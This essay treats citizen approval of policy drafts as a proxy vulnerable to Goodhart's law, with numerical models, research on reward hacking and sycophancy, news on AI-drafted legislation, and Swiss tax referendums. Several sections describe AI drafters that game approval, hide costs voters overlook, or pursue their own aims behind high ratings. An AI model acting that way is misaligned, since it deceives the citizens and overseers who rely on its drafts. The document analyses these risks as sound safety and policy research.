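# Drafting policy to win citizen approval as a Goodhart failure

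## Citizen approval as a measure of good policy

In citizen review, citizens can approve or reject a draft policy but do not write it. Suppose a city uses it for a measure that cuts each household's water bill by 60 euros a year for four years. The utility funds the cut by postponing the replacement of old mains, which the draft describes as "flexible scheduling of capital works". The measure passes easily because everyone can see the 60 euros and hardly anyone can judge the schedule. In the seventh year the mains start to burst, and emergency repairs cost each household 900 euros more than steady replacement would have, compared with the 240 euros it saved on bills.

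The vote recorded approval, but the city wanted public benefit, meaning how much a policy improves citizens' lives over its whole term, including effects they did not foresee. Approval served as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what one cares about. It is often a decent proxy, since people know a good deal about their own lives and tend to reject drafts that plainly hurt them. (Some political philosophers, including Philip Pettit, also value the power to approve for its own sake.) Approval becomes less reliable as a proxy when the drafter, whoever writes the policy, has a strong reason to win the vote. A drafter can win votes by finding better policies, but also by using flattering wording, delaying costs until after the vote, or including provisions that voters cannot evaluate.

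No AI system currently drafts policy by searching through thousands of drafts for one that citizens will approve. Evidence about how well approval would still measure good policy under those conditions has to come from simple models, from human governments that needed a yes vote, and from AI systems trained on people's ratings.

### Goodhart's law in a policy vote

In a 1975 paper on monetary management, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone tries to use them for control. The popular version, now known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens. They write G for the goal and M for the metric. In a policy vote, G is public benefit and M is approval.

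In the mildest mechanism, the regressional one, M equals G plus noise, so selecting for high M also selects for noise. If a city polls residents on fifty drafts and adopts the most popular, that draft is probably better than average, but noise, such as a catchy name or a poll taken in a good week, probably raised its score too. If benefit and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a draft that scores ten points above the average has an expected benefit only five points above the average. Picking the top scorer is still the right choice, but its score overstates the benefit the city can expect.

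In the extremal variant, the metric tracks the goal within the ordinary range but not far outside it. Among ordinary budgets, low taxes and good services may well go together because some cities are better run than others, and voters are right to like both. But the budget with the highest approval combines a huge tax cut with a huge rise in spending, which only borrowing can fund. Nobody has compared approval with benefit among budgets of that kind.

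Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises a measure without improving what the measure is meant to track. Suppose policies with a clear one-page summary have usually turned out well, because officials who understand their own plan can explain it. A drafter that attaches a clear summary to every policy will gain approval without improving the policies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a close parallel from AI training. If longer answers happen to be better because they carry more information, a system that selects for length gets longer answers of the same quality.

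The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires another party who has its own goal and knows which metric counts. *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, by Sanders and Schneier, describes a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict commercial use of data on schoolchildren. Education advocates who cared about privacy liked the bill, but Microsoft's lobbyists had prompted it in order to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

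Whether optimizing a proxy merely stops helping or does real damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model, M = G + error, where M is the measure and G is the goal. When the errors follow a normal distribution, only a weak form of the law appears. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M, and a higher score there is a sign of a worse option. In a vote, the error is whatever makes a draft look better than it is. A good slogan can add only a limited amount of error, while a clause that commits a city to open-ended liabilities can add an unlimited amount. This is a reason to worry more about hidden effects than about spin, although nobody seems to have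 measured the tails for actual legislation.

### Two drafters that look alike

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. The objection is fair for policy drafting, because the category covers two quite different kinds of drafter.

One kind of drafter seeks approval itself. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the "cobra effect", after a supposed episode in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The agent produces the metric because an authority rewards it. A ministry whose officials earn promotion by winning referendums is in this position, and so is an AI system that gets its reward from yes votes. Such a drafter neglects the water mains because the 60 euros wins votes and the pipes do not.

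The other drafter has its own aim and needs approval only to get past the voters. The Massachusetts bill fits this case. If 50 per cent carries the measure, such a drafter can settle for 55 and give up further support to include clauses that serve its aim. Across many drafts, those clauses will all push policy in the same direction. An approval-seeker's hidden harms should look more haphazard, appearing wherever voters happen not to look.

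The two kinds of drafter also need different remedies. If citizens rate a policy again ten years later, once they have seen its consequences, and that rating feeds back into the reward, the approval-seeker has a reason to maintain the pipes. But a drafter with its own aim would treat the later rating as another obstacle to get past.

Congress already has an open and fairly innocent example of legislation drafted to pass a test. The Republican Study Committee, a conservative group in the House, built a tool nicknamed the Byrd Bot, which generates legislation that complies with a Senate rule requiring provisions in certain bills to have a budgetary effect. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reported that the tool was used on a package of $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. The caucus chose the policy aims and used the tool to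 draft text that would satisfy the rule.

An AI system usually learns to aim for approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the reward model. The predicted rating is thus a proxy for the actual rating, which is itself a proxy for quality.

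Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user instead of what is true or useful. RLHF would probably produce it if raters sometimes prefer agreement to correction. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, uses chatbots in her legislative work. She told McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, that a legislator is often building a case for a bill, and that a tool inclined to validate opinions will help build it regardless of its merits.

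A sycophantic model does not need an agenda, so it belongs with the approval-seekers. But high ratings alone do not show that a model is an approval-seeker, since a model with its own aim and enough understanding of its situation would also earn them. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set that possibility aside on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

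### Christiano's argument and its critics

The best-known statement of the worry is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He compares getting Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. To get Bob's vote, one can try many messages and keep those that work, or build a good model of Bob and search for whatever moves him. Trial and error is not enough to help Bob judge Alice, because there is no score to learn from, so one has to understand what one is doing. Christiano argues that machine learning makes the searching far easier, so goals that people can measure quickly will advance faster than goals they cannot.

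Legislation is one of Christiano's examples. It may come under pressure "to seem like it is addressing real problems", and he expects that it will eventually do so by weakening people's ability to perceive the problems at all, with ever more convincing stories about where the world is going. He grants that people will notice and patch the proxies for a while, but he claims that the patching will become too hard for unaided human reasoning as the systems grow more complex, and that there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The second half of his essay deals with influence-seeking systems that perform well in training because doing so is a good way to get influence. The two halves correspond closely to the two drafters.

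A critic writing at the end of the 2010s was unsure why anyone should find the first half likely. The critic began with historical precedent, arguing that people try a new tool on everything and soon notice where it fails. In the late 1940s, George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to plan his own diet, and theGoodhart-style result included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the new solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds, he gave up on the method and ate sensibly.

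One reply was that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, which he was free to ignore, whereas Christiano has in mind systems that act with some autonomy and make subtler mistakes. Another was that the scenario applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy, which has no real precedent. Under citizen review, voters keep Dantzig's power to refuse, which protects them from obvious mistakes like the vinegar. It protects them much less from subtle ones, like a diet that tastes fine but lacks a vitamin. The postponed water mains are a mistake of this kind. The legislative version also doesn't need AI to run the economy, only a drafting office and a vote.

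The critic also objected that machine learning was already in wide use without evidence of such failures. Defenders cited disputes over unfair classifiers, since nobody can measure fairness directly, and social media algorithms that maximize clicks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that these algorithms change users' opinions to make the users easier to predict. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, answered that the company had since changed its approach. The exchange settled little, and it took place before chatbots trained on human ratings were widely used, so the evidence available now is of a different kind.

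The last objection was that progress could be lopsided in many ways, and the difference between what is easy and what is hard to measure is only one of them. Machine learning also did better where data were plentiful than where they were scarce, and it was poor at learning causes. A defender of the focus on measurement replied that further progress would probably remove these other weaknesses, while the gap between what people measure and what they mean was the most likely to last, though the same defender thought models might learn to close that gap too. This is debatable as a general forecast, but the objection has little force for citizen review because the gap is built into the procedure, which measures approval on polling day even though a policy's benefits take decades to appear.

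### How far AI drafting has come

*AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) reports that a Brazilian municipality passed the first known AI-written law in 2023. The legislators who voted on it did not know that ChatGPT had been involved, and Sanders and Schneier say it is unclear whether knowing would have made a difference.

US congressional staff routinely use chatbots to write amendments and speeches and to prepare questions for hearings, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). One office filed a summary of a defense amendment with the words "Claude responded" still in it. House guidance forbids staff from letting AI finalize legislation, but most of the staff interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of formal discipline.

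Much of the resulting text goes to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn proposals into bills. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, cites a Politico report in which a person who has advised the office on AI says it now spends more time repairing AI-drafted bills than it would need to write them from scratch. The office was already under strain. Its head told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025) that it received 5,623 requests for legislation in the first 60 days of the Congress that opened in January 2025, up 72 per cent from 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. Burke did not attribute the rise to AI. He also mentioned a new "formatting only" track, on which clients can have their own text put into proper form with no legal review. This could make it easier to slip a clause into a bill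 unnoticed.

The executive branch has more ambitious plans. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel told staff that drafting a rule should take no more than 20 minutes and that "good enough" would do. The department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. The public can comment on federal rules but doesn't vote on them, so citizens don't approve these rules either. By July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) had reported concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

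In each of these cases, the draft has to satisfy a staffer or an official. The cases still lack a reward that depends on citizens' votes.

Sanders and Schneier describe a component that would make such a reward more dangerous, a system that automates microlegislation. The political scientist Amy McKay coined that term for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests. She studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that a Senate committee considered in 2009, along with the positions and donations of 866 lobbying groups. She found that lobbyists' comments turned directly into amendments and that donations to committee members raised an amendment's chances. In the system Sanders and Schneier imagine, a language model proposes millions of small changes to a bill, an economic model estimates what each is worth to the client, and another program works out which legislators to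 press.

The proposing model has to predict what readers will notice as well as write the provision. Developers tune language models to summarize long documents in the way people expect, and Sanders and Schneier point out that the same skill could let a model predict how easily a human reader would detect a provision's true effect. If an ordinary summary of the bill leaves a clause out, a hurried reader will probably miss it too. Lobbyists have always guessed at this, but with a numerical prediction, a program can search for the clause with the largest effect and the smallest chance of discovery.

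They were writing about lobbyists, who draft policy with their own aims, and they called the full system theoretical but plausible. A drafter seeking approval would not need the predictor. If it keeps the drafts that win and discards those that lose, it will drift towards policies whose downsides voters overlook, whether or not it has any internal representation of hiding them.

The same tools can serve the people doing the checking, with mixed results so far. The Congressional Research Service tested AI on summaries of bills, and under 3 per cent of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Estonia had better luck. An error in legislation there let online casinos escape tax, at a cost to the state of about 2 million euros a month, and it was a member of the public who flagged it, with a homemade AI error-finder, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in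 *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*

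## A worked model of a drafter, its drafts and the voters

Whether a search for yes votes helps citizens or hurts them depends on how approval and benefit go together across the drafts a drafter might write. A small numerical model shows how. Each draft has three numbers. V is the merit that voters can see, such as the 60 euros off the water bill. F is framing, which covers anything that moves votes without changing how the policy works. U is the hidden effects, good or bad, that voters cannot judge when they vote. Approval A and benefit B are then:

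A = V + F

B = V + U

A draft passes if A is above 0, and keeping the status quo is worth 0. V and F are independent standard normal variables, so each averages 0 and is between -1 and 1 for about two thirds of drafts, and a draft's merit doesn't help predict its framing.

### The most popular of 100 drafts

In the first case, hidden effects are unrelated to what voters see, so U is a third independent standard normal. Half of all drafts pass, and those that pass have an average approval of 1.13. Since V and F vary equally, on average half of any approval score is merit and half is framing. A passing draft chosen at random therefore has an average visible merit of about 0.56, which is also its average value to citizens because hidden effects average zero. The vote does some good, although one in three passing drafts leaves citizens worse off than the status quo.

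Now suppose the drafter writes 100 drafts, uses polling or a program that predicts votes to find the most popular one, and puts only that one to the vote. The highest of 100 standard normal values averages 2.51. A is the sum of two standard normal variables and has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the winner's approval is about 3.55. Half of that is merit, so the winner's merit is about 1.77, three times that of a random passing draft. Selecting only for approval therefore benefits citizens considerably in this case, and the chance that the winning draft harms them falls to about one in twelve.

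The winner's score is still twice its benefit. This gap is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, also known as the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected gap as the noise's share of the score's variance, times the score's standard deviation, times the expected maximum. Here that is 0.5 × 1.41 × 2.51, or 1.77 again. The bias is also large for bad proposals that get through. If a draft's true benefit is −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, it passes about 16 per cent of the time, and when it does, its score is too high by 1.53 on average.

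### When hidden costs pay for visible merit

It is optimistic to assume that hidden effects are independent of visible merit. In the water example, neglecting the pipes made the lower bill possible, so the same clause produced both the visible merit and the hidden harm. To model this, let U = −kV, where k is the hidden harm per unit of visible merit. (In the water example, k was 900/240, or 3.75.) Benefit becomes (1 − k)V. The winner of 100 drafts still has a V of about 1.77, so its benefit is about (1 − k) × 1.77.

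Citizens gain 0.89 at k = 0.5, gain nothing at k = 1, and lose 0.89 at k = 1.5. With a random passing draft at k = 1.5, they would have lost only 0.28, so the search itself harms them at this k, and a longer search harms them more.

The general condition follows from a property of normal variables. If A and B are jointly normal with averages of zero, the expected benefit of a draft with a given approval lies on a straight line:

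expected B = (Cov(A, B) / Var(A)) × A

Cov(A, B) is the covariance of approval and benefit. It is positive when higher approval tends to go with higher benefit, and negative when it tends to go with lower benefit. The most popular draft has a large positive A, so its expected benefit has the same sign as the covariance. In this model, selecting for approval harms citizens on average only if approval and benefit are negatively correlated.

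This is quite a demanding condition. Because V and F are independent, the covariance comes to

Cov(A, B) = Var(V) + Cov(V, U) + Cov(F, U)

and the first term is 1. If framing has nothing to do with hidden effects, Cov(V, U) has to be below −1. That is impossible if hidden effects vary no more than visible merit does, since even perfect opposition between the two would only bring the total to zero. The hidden effects have to be bigger than the visible ones, as they were with the pipes. Otherwise, framing has to make up the difference. Suppose U has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.6 with both V and F, perhaps because the drafter spends most on publicity where there is most to hide. The covariance is then −0.2, and the winner of 100 drafts costs citizens about 0.35.

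*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the same slope for any jointly normal goal and error. The slope is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For a vote, the error is F − U, and the fraction reduces to the one above. The result assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive slope and so excludes the case in which selection does harm. The paper also proves that the correlation between goal and score among the very top scorers approaches zero, even while the expected goal keeps rising. A city that has narrowed a thousand drafts to the five best liked would learn little about which of the five is best by asking which is most popular, though all five are probably good.

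Only the correlation among the drafts that the drafter searches matters. A normal model leaves out the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which that correlation fails outside the ordinary range. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking, the AI term for gaming a score, as optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true goal under ordinary behaviour and getting a worse result than ordinary behaviour would. In one of its examples, traffic control, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally, but a system that optimizes speed makes commutes worse than they are under normal driving.

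### A drafter that gains what citizens lose

The approval-seeker served citizens well when hidden effects were independent. In the same case, a drafter with its own aim might instead gain whatever citizens lose through U. About 50 of its 100 drafts would pass, and it would submit the one of those with the lowest U. The lowest of 50 standard normal values averages −2.25, and passing drafts have an average visible merit of 0.56, so the policy would be worth about −1.7 to citizens.

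The voters and the set of drafts are unchanged. The correlation between approval and benefit is still 0.5, but it offers no protection here because this drafter doesn't choose by approval. The vote limits the damage somewhat. Without it, the drafter could choose the draft with the lowest U of all 100, a loss of 2.51.

The result depends on the drafter knowing U. A hostile drafter that knew no more about U than the voters would have to choose roughly at random from the passing drafts, and citizens would gain.

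More drafts mean more optimization pressure, and the table gives the average outcomes as the search grows.

| Drafts written | Approval of the most popular draft | Its benefit if U is independent | Its benefit if U = −1.5V | Benefit of the passing draft with the lowest independent U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | −0.54 | −0.56 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −0.89 | −1.68 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.15 | −2.47 |
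| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −1.36 | −3.11 |

An AI drafter could write 10,000 drafts about as easily as a ministry writes ten. But when the variables are normally distributed, the returns from extra drafts diminish quickly. Going from 100 drafts to 10,000 raises the approval-seeker's gains or losses by about half and nearly doubles what the hostile drafter takes.

### Why merit and hidden costs might be opposed

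So far k has been an arbitrary number, but a fixed budget gives a reason to expect such a number. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people care about several attributes and there is a limit on how much of them all is possible at once. A machine maximizes a score that counts only some of the attributes.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement, because they are easier to measure. As the machine optimizes the score, true value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the highest possible true value is 20, with 5 for each.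 The score is highest with about 7 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the other two, which gives a true value of about 14.

Their first theorem is that when a machine settles on the highest score, it has driven every omitted attribute to its minimum. If any omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could score higher by moving some resources from it to an attribute that counts. The argument needs limited resources and attributes that all draw on them, and a city budget roughly fits both conditions. Voters see the bill and the new tram, and the drafter can improve both by taking money from pipes and reserves. The first euros it takes may do no harm, because the maintenance budget had some waste, but later ones do a lot. In terms of the numerical model, k would rise as the search goes on.

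However, an attribute can reach its minimum without causing a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It's too weak because the minimum might not be low. In Neth's example, there are two goods, x and y, neither of which can be negative. True value is x + y, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. A machine that maximizes x alone ends up with x at 4.25 and y at 0. If it started with 3 of each, value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, value rises from 4 to 4.25, so people are better off despite losing all their y. The condition is too strong because it rules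 out any measure of value with a lower limit, though optimizing a proxy can plainly do harm even when there is such a limit.

Neth proposes two replacements. "Minimal Balance" assumes that the best possible state has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum, so maximizing the proxy never reaches that state. "Actual Balance", which is more useful for a vote, assumes that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If that holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Water mains seem to satisfy this assumption, since no saving on bills would make up for a city without working pipes. Many other omitted attributes probably don't, such as the upkeep of a monument that hardly anyone visits.

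Both results concern the long run, and neither establishes how long that is. A single draft put to one vote may stop well short of the harmful region, but a drafting office that learns from repeated votes could eventually reach it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies, holding the omitted attributes fixed and repeatedly revising the score so that it counts whatever matters most at the moment. A law that ring-fences the maintenance budget would be an example of the first. Neth objects that both remedies require people to measure things they left out because they couldn't measure them. A more modest rule would be to stop when things get worse, but Neth concedes that the effects may come late. With the water mains, the first sign of trouble came in the seventh year.

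### Errors with heavy tails

All the numbers above rely on normal variables, for which extreme values are very rare. Framing could have a heavier tail, so that one draft in a few thousand is extremely popular with voters for reasons unrelated to merit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the score threshold rises, the average true value of the options above it falls back to the average of all options. If the error is independent but light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the options above the threshold rises without limit.

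If merit is normally distributed and framing is heavy-tailed, a draft with an approval of 20 is far more likely to have unusually successful framing than an exceptionally good policy. The winning draft is then worth about as much as one picked at random, which in this model is 0. Heavy tails alone therefore make the search useless, but they don't leave citizens worse off than under the status quo.

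A high overall correlation between measure and goal gives little protection against such errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives a rough rule under which a correlation of 0.9 justifies choosing from the top 49 per cent, but no smaller a share. Picking one draft out of 100 means choosing from the top 1 per cent, and by the same rule that is safe only with a correlation of 0.99995.

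Real damage requires the error to depend on the quality of the draft. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that even normally distributed errors can make the winner worse than a random choice if they vary most among the worst options. For example, voters might judge modest reforms fairly accurately but be very unsure about open-ended guarantees, which tend to be bad. Most guarantees would then look bad, but some would look wonderful and win. In one of the paper's simulations where selection failed in this way, the score still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83, so checking its ordinary performance would have given little warning. In a heavy-tailed example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors go with low values, and the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum.

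Kwa and colleagues add a case with milder dependence, in which error is large for options within one standard deviation of the average and absent elsewhere. Voters would then judge excellent drafts accurately, but the highest scores would go to mediocre drafts they had misjudged. The error is unbiased at every level of quality, which many people would consider enough.

How common any of this is among voters is unknown, but tests of reward models give some idea. Kwa and colleagues tested two and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although they think the errors are probably not independent of quality. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of a reward model with a task. In six of them, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than average. In their simulations with the heaviest tails, selection began to backfire within 512 candidates. With a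 milder tail, the results were still improving at that point, although theory predicts an eventual decline. A drafter that tests a few hundred drafts may therefore stop before selection begins to backfire.

### Voters who make no mistakes

Framing and hidden effects work on voters who misjudge a draft. But *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that someone who controls the evidence can benefit from persuading even a perfect reasoner. In its example, a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge by choosing which tests to run. The example applies directly to a policy vote.

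Suppose 30 per cent of drafts are good, and voters approve a draft if they are at least 50 per cent confident that it is good. With no further evidence, they reject every draft. With an evaluation that sorts every draft correctly, they approve 30 in 100. If the drafter designs the evaluation, for instance by choosing the pilot district, the indicators and the closing date, it can get more drafts approved. The design that gets the most drafts approved gives favourable reports to all 30 good drafts and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half of the drafts with favourable reports are then good, which just meets the voters' threshold, so they approve all 60, including the 30 bad ones.

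The voters know how the evaluation works and draw the correct conclusion from it. If a good draft is worth 1 to them and a bad one −1, they gain 30 and lose 30, which leaves them no better off than if they had rejected everything. An evaluation that sorted the drafts correctly would have earned them 30. The drafter has kept the whole value of the evidence for itself by adding bad drafts to the good ones until voters were indifferent between approving and rejecting.

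This depends on the drafter being unable to hide or distort a result, and on voters having no evidence of their own. Voters would be more suspicious of a drafter that could hide unfavourable reports. The drafter's success also depends on how much confidence voters require, because the share of drafts that pass is 30 per cent divided by that confidence. If voters require 75 per cent, only 40 drafts in 100 pass, and 10 of those are bad. More demanding voters therefore get a more accurate evaluation.

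*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the analysis to voters who want different things. One of its examples has three voters, who can be pictured as three districts with one vote each. One district would get a new hospital, but nobody knows which. That district would gain 1.1, and the other two would each lose 1 in taxes. On average each district would lose 0.3, so without more information all three vote no. If a study revealed the location, the two losing districts would vote no.

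A politician who wants the hospital can commission a study that rules out one of the losing districts and reveals nothing more. The other two now have an even chance each, which is worth 0.05 to them, so they vote yes. Whichever district the study rules out, the other two form a majority, so the hospital always passes. On average, every district is worse off than it would have been without the study.

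More generally, Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, the politician's choice of study never makes a majority better off than voting with no study. Under unanimity it makes nobody worse off on average, because every voter has a veto. Suppose a majority would have rejected the proposal without a study, and all voters agree on which circumstances make it better or worse. Then a majority does at least as well under any supermajority rule as under simple majority. If voters also agree on when the proposal deserves to pass, unanimity is the best rule for everyone. Higher thresholds can help because the politician must run a more informative study to convince voters who are harder to please. But when voters' interests differ, a high threshold can block proposals that most of them would want.

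Voters who agree in this way would do even better to announce that they will reject anything without a fully revealing test. Alonso and Câmara point out that this threat isn't credible, because a majority will want to approve once a fairly good test has come out well. Voters can stick to a voting rule more easily than to such a threat.

In the numerical model, a stricter pass mark reduces the harm done by the hostile drafter but not by the approval-seeker. If a draft needs an approval above 1 instead of 0, only about 24 of 100 pass and their visible merit averages 0.92, so the hostile drafter's choice leaves citizens worse off by about 1.03 instead of 1.68. The draft the approval-seeker chooses scores 3.55, which passes either mark, and at k = 1.5 it still leaves citizens worse off by 0.89.

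## Swiss votes on company tax, 2008 to 2019

Swiss citizens can review federal laws through the optional referendum. After parliament passes a law, opponents have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures, and if they succeed, the law goes to a national vote decided by a simple majority. Since any well-organised group can force a vote, government and parliament have to draft with one in mind. They want voters to approve the law, but they also have policy aims of their own.

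### The 2008 vote

In March 2007 parliament passed a package of tax relief for companies and their shareholders. The Social Democrats challenged it with support from the trade unions, according to Swissinfo's *Photo finish decides vote on company tax cuts*. On 24 February 2008, 938,744 people voted yes and 918,990 voted no, a margin of 19,754.

Before a federal vote, every voter receives a booklet in which the government explains the proposal. *Urteil vom 20. Dezember 2011* (2011), a later ruling by the country's highest court, the Bundesgericht, reproduces the booklet's passage on money. The government expected the federation to lose about 56 million francs from lower taxes on dividends and 27 million from lower taxes on owners who wind up a business. The cantons might lose up to 850 million, depending on how much of the relief they adopted. The government called these losses bearable and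 expected growth to turn them into gains in the long run. In the same booklet, opponents warned of losses of up to 2 billion.

In March 2011 the government estimated the losses at 4 to 6 billion francs over ten years. The finance minister, Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, told parliament that the booklet had contained no errors but had been incomplete. Seferovic (2013), in *Die Kassation von mangelhaften Volksabstimmungen auf Bundesebene*, calculates that the losses were four to six times the 933 million that voters had seen as the maximum. That multiple is unreliable because, as Seferovic notes, the booklet gave no period for its figures. If they were yearly, the federal losses alone would come to 830 million over ten years, and the maximum including the cantons to 9.3 billion, more than the 2011 estimate. The booklet's real fault was that it gave no figure for the provision that caused most of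 the federal loss.

That provision concerned capital that shareholders had paid into a company. Suppose a company sells a share with a face value of 10 francs for 100 francs. Under the old rules, it could later repay the 10 francs tax-free, but the other 90 counted as taxable income for the shareholder when repaid. The reform made the 90 tax-free as well. A good argument for this is that shareholders are only getting their own money back. But a company with both profits and paid-in capital can choose which to pay out, and when it returns capital instead of paying a dividend, the state loses the tax on that dividend.

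The size of the loss depended on how much old capital qualified. In its 2005 proposal to parliament, the government considered only newly paid-in capital, so the losses would have built up slowly. The final law covered contributions made since 1 January 1997, so when the provision took effect in 2011, companies could draw on about fourteen years of contributions at once.

Nobody knew how large that stock was. Companies did not have to show it on their balance sheets, and most had no reason to work it out until the new rule was about to apply. The government later argued that a survey of the roughly 300,000 companies concerned would have been unreliable, because none had to answer. Even with a good figure for the stock, officials would have had to guess how many companies would replace dividends with tax-free repayments. In its 2005 proposal, the government had warned parliament that the resulting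 tax losses could not be reliably estimated, but voters did not get this warning.

### A flawed vote and a valid law

Daniel Jositsch, a voter from the canton of Zurich, asked the courts to annul the result. The Bundesgericht did not object to the forecast merely because it was wrong. In an earlier case about Zurich airport, air traffic soon far exceeded the official forecast, but the court still upheld the vote because the authorities had prepared the forecast carefully, explained its basis and pointed out its uncertainty.

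In 2008 voters did not know that a central part of the reform had no estimate. The court held that if the government couldn't give a figure, it should at least have said so. The precise figures of 56 and 27 million made matters worse by suggesting that officials could estimate the losses and had them under control. Nobody mentioned that the reform reached back to 1997 either. Voters could see from the opponents' figure of 2 billion that the cost was in dispute, but not what was missing from the official figures. The judges concluded that the government had violated the constitutional freedom of the vote and that the violation might have changed the result because the margin was so narrow.

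The court nevertheless let the law stand. Most of it had been in force since 2009, and companies had made plans and payments that relied on it. Undoing these retroactively would have grossly breached good faith and been close to impossible in practice. Cancelling the relief only for the future would have treated companies unequally, depending on how quickly they had acted. The court added that a repeat vote could hardly be held under the same conditions as the first.

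Seferovic, a public lawyer at the University of Zurich, finds this unconvincing. He thinks the court would have had to annul the result if the vote had been cantonal. The argument from unequal treatment is too broad, since it would apply to any law that a court strikes down. As for legal certainty, the court had already rejected a similar argument from the government of Bern, which had secretly manipulated a vote on which canton the Laufental, a valley in the north-west, should belong to, and then opposed a repeat because normal political life had resumed.

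Seferovic takes his alternative from a 1986 vote on tax law in Zurich, which the court annulled while leaving the new law in force until citizens could vote again. In the federal case, too, the court could have ordered a new vote and kept the tax relief in place until then. If voters had rejected the law, it would have ended that day, and companies would have had several months to adjust. Seferovic concedes that the federal law involved more money and had been in force longer, but neither difference seems to rule out this solution.

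The cost of the provision became visible only once companies used it, and by then their use of it was a reason not to reopen the vote. If courts generally reason this way, they will rarely annul a vote over costs that appear only after a law takes effect, and drafters have the most to gain from leaving out those costs.

The provision's cost is less certain than the scandal suggested. In *Wo sind die milliardenhohen Steuerausfälle?*, the business federation economiesuisse points out that the federal withholding tax, which companies pay on dividends, brought in 4.9 billion francs in 2011, compared with the 3.7 billion budgeted. It attributes the extra revenue to another part of the reform, the lower tax on dividends, which encouraged companies to distribute more profit. But the withholding tax might have brought in even more without the new provision, so the figure doesn't establish how much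 the provision cost.

The federal tax administration later estimated the loss at 400 to 600 million francs a year, according to a University of Bern chronicle (Benteli, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024, in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*). The estimate leaves out companies that moved to Switzerland after the reform. The tax administration thought the growth and revenue they brought might make up for the loss, but lacked the data to be sure. So the vote is good evidence that voters approved a reform whose cost they couldn't judge, but weaker evidence that the reform left them worse off.

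### If in doubt, vote no

The next reform followed pressure from the European Union, which had long objected that Swiss cantons taxed the foreign profits of holding companies more lightly than domestic profits. Parliament agreed to abolish the privilege and, to keep the companies in the country, created new deductions that any canton could offer. One let a company deduct interest it had never paid, calculated as if it had borrowed part of its own capital. The government expected the federation to lose about 1.3 billion francs a year and the cantons to lose further revenue that was harder to predict.

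Most of the large parties and the main business associations supported the reform, and 88 per cent of the newspaper advertisements in the campaign were for it. On 12 February 2017, 59.1 per cent of voters rejected it.

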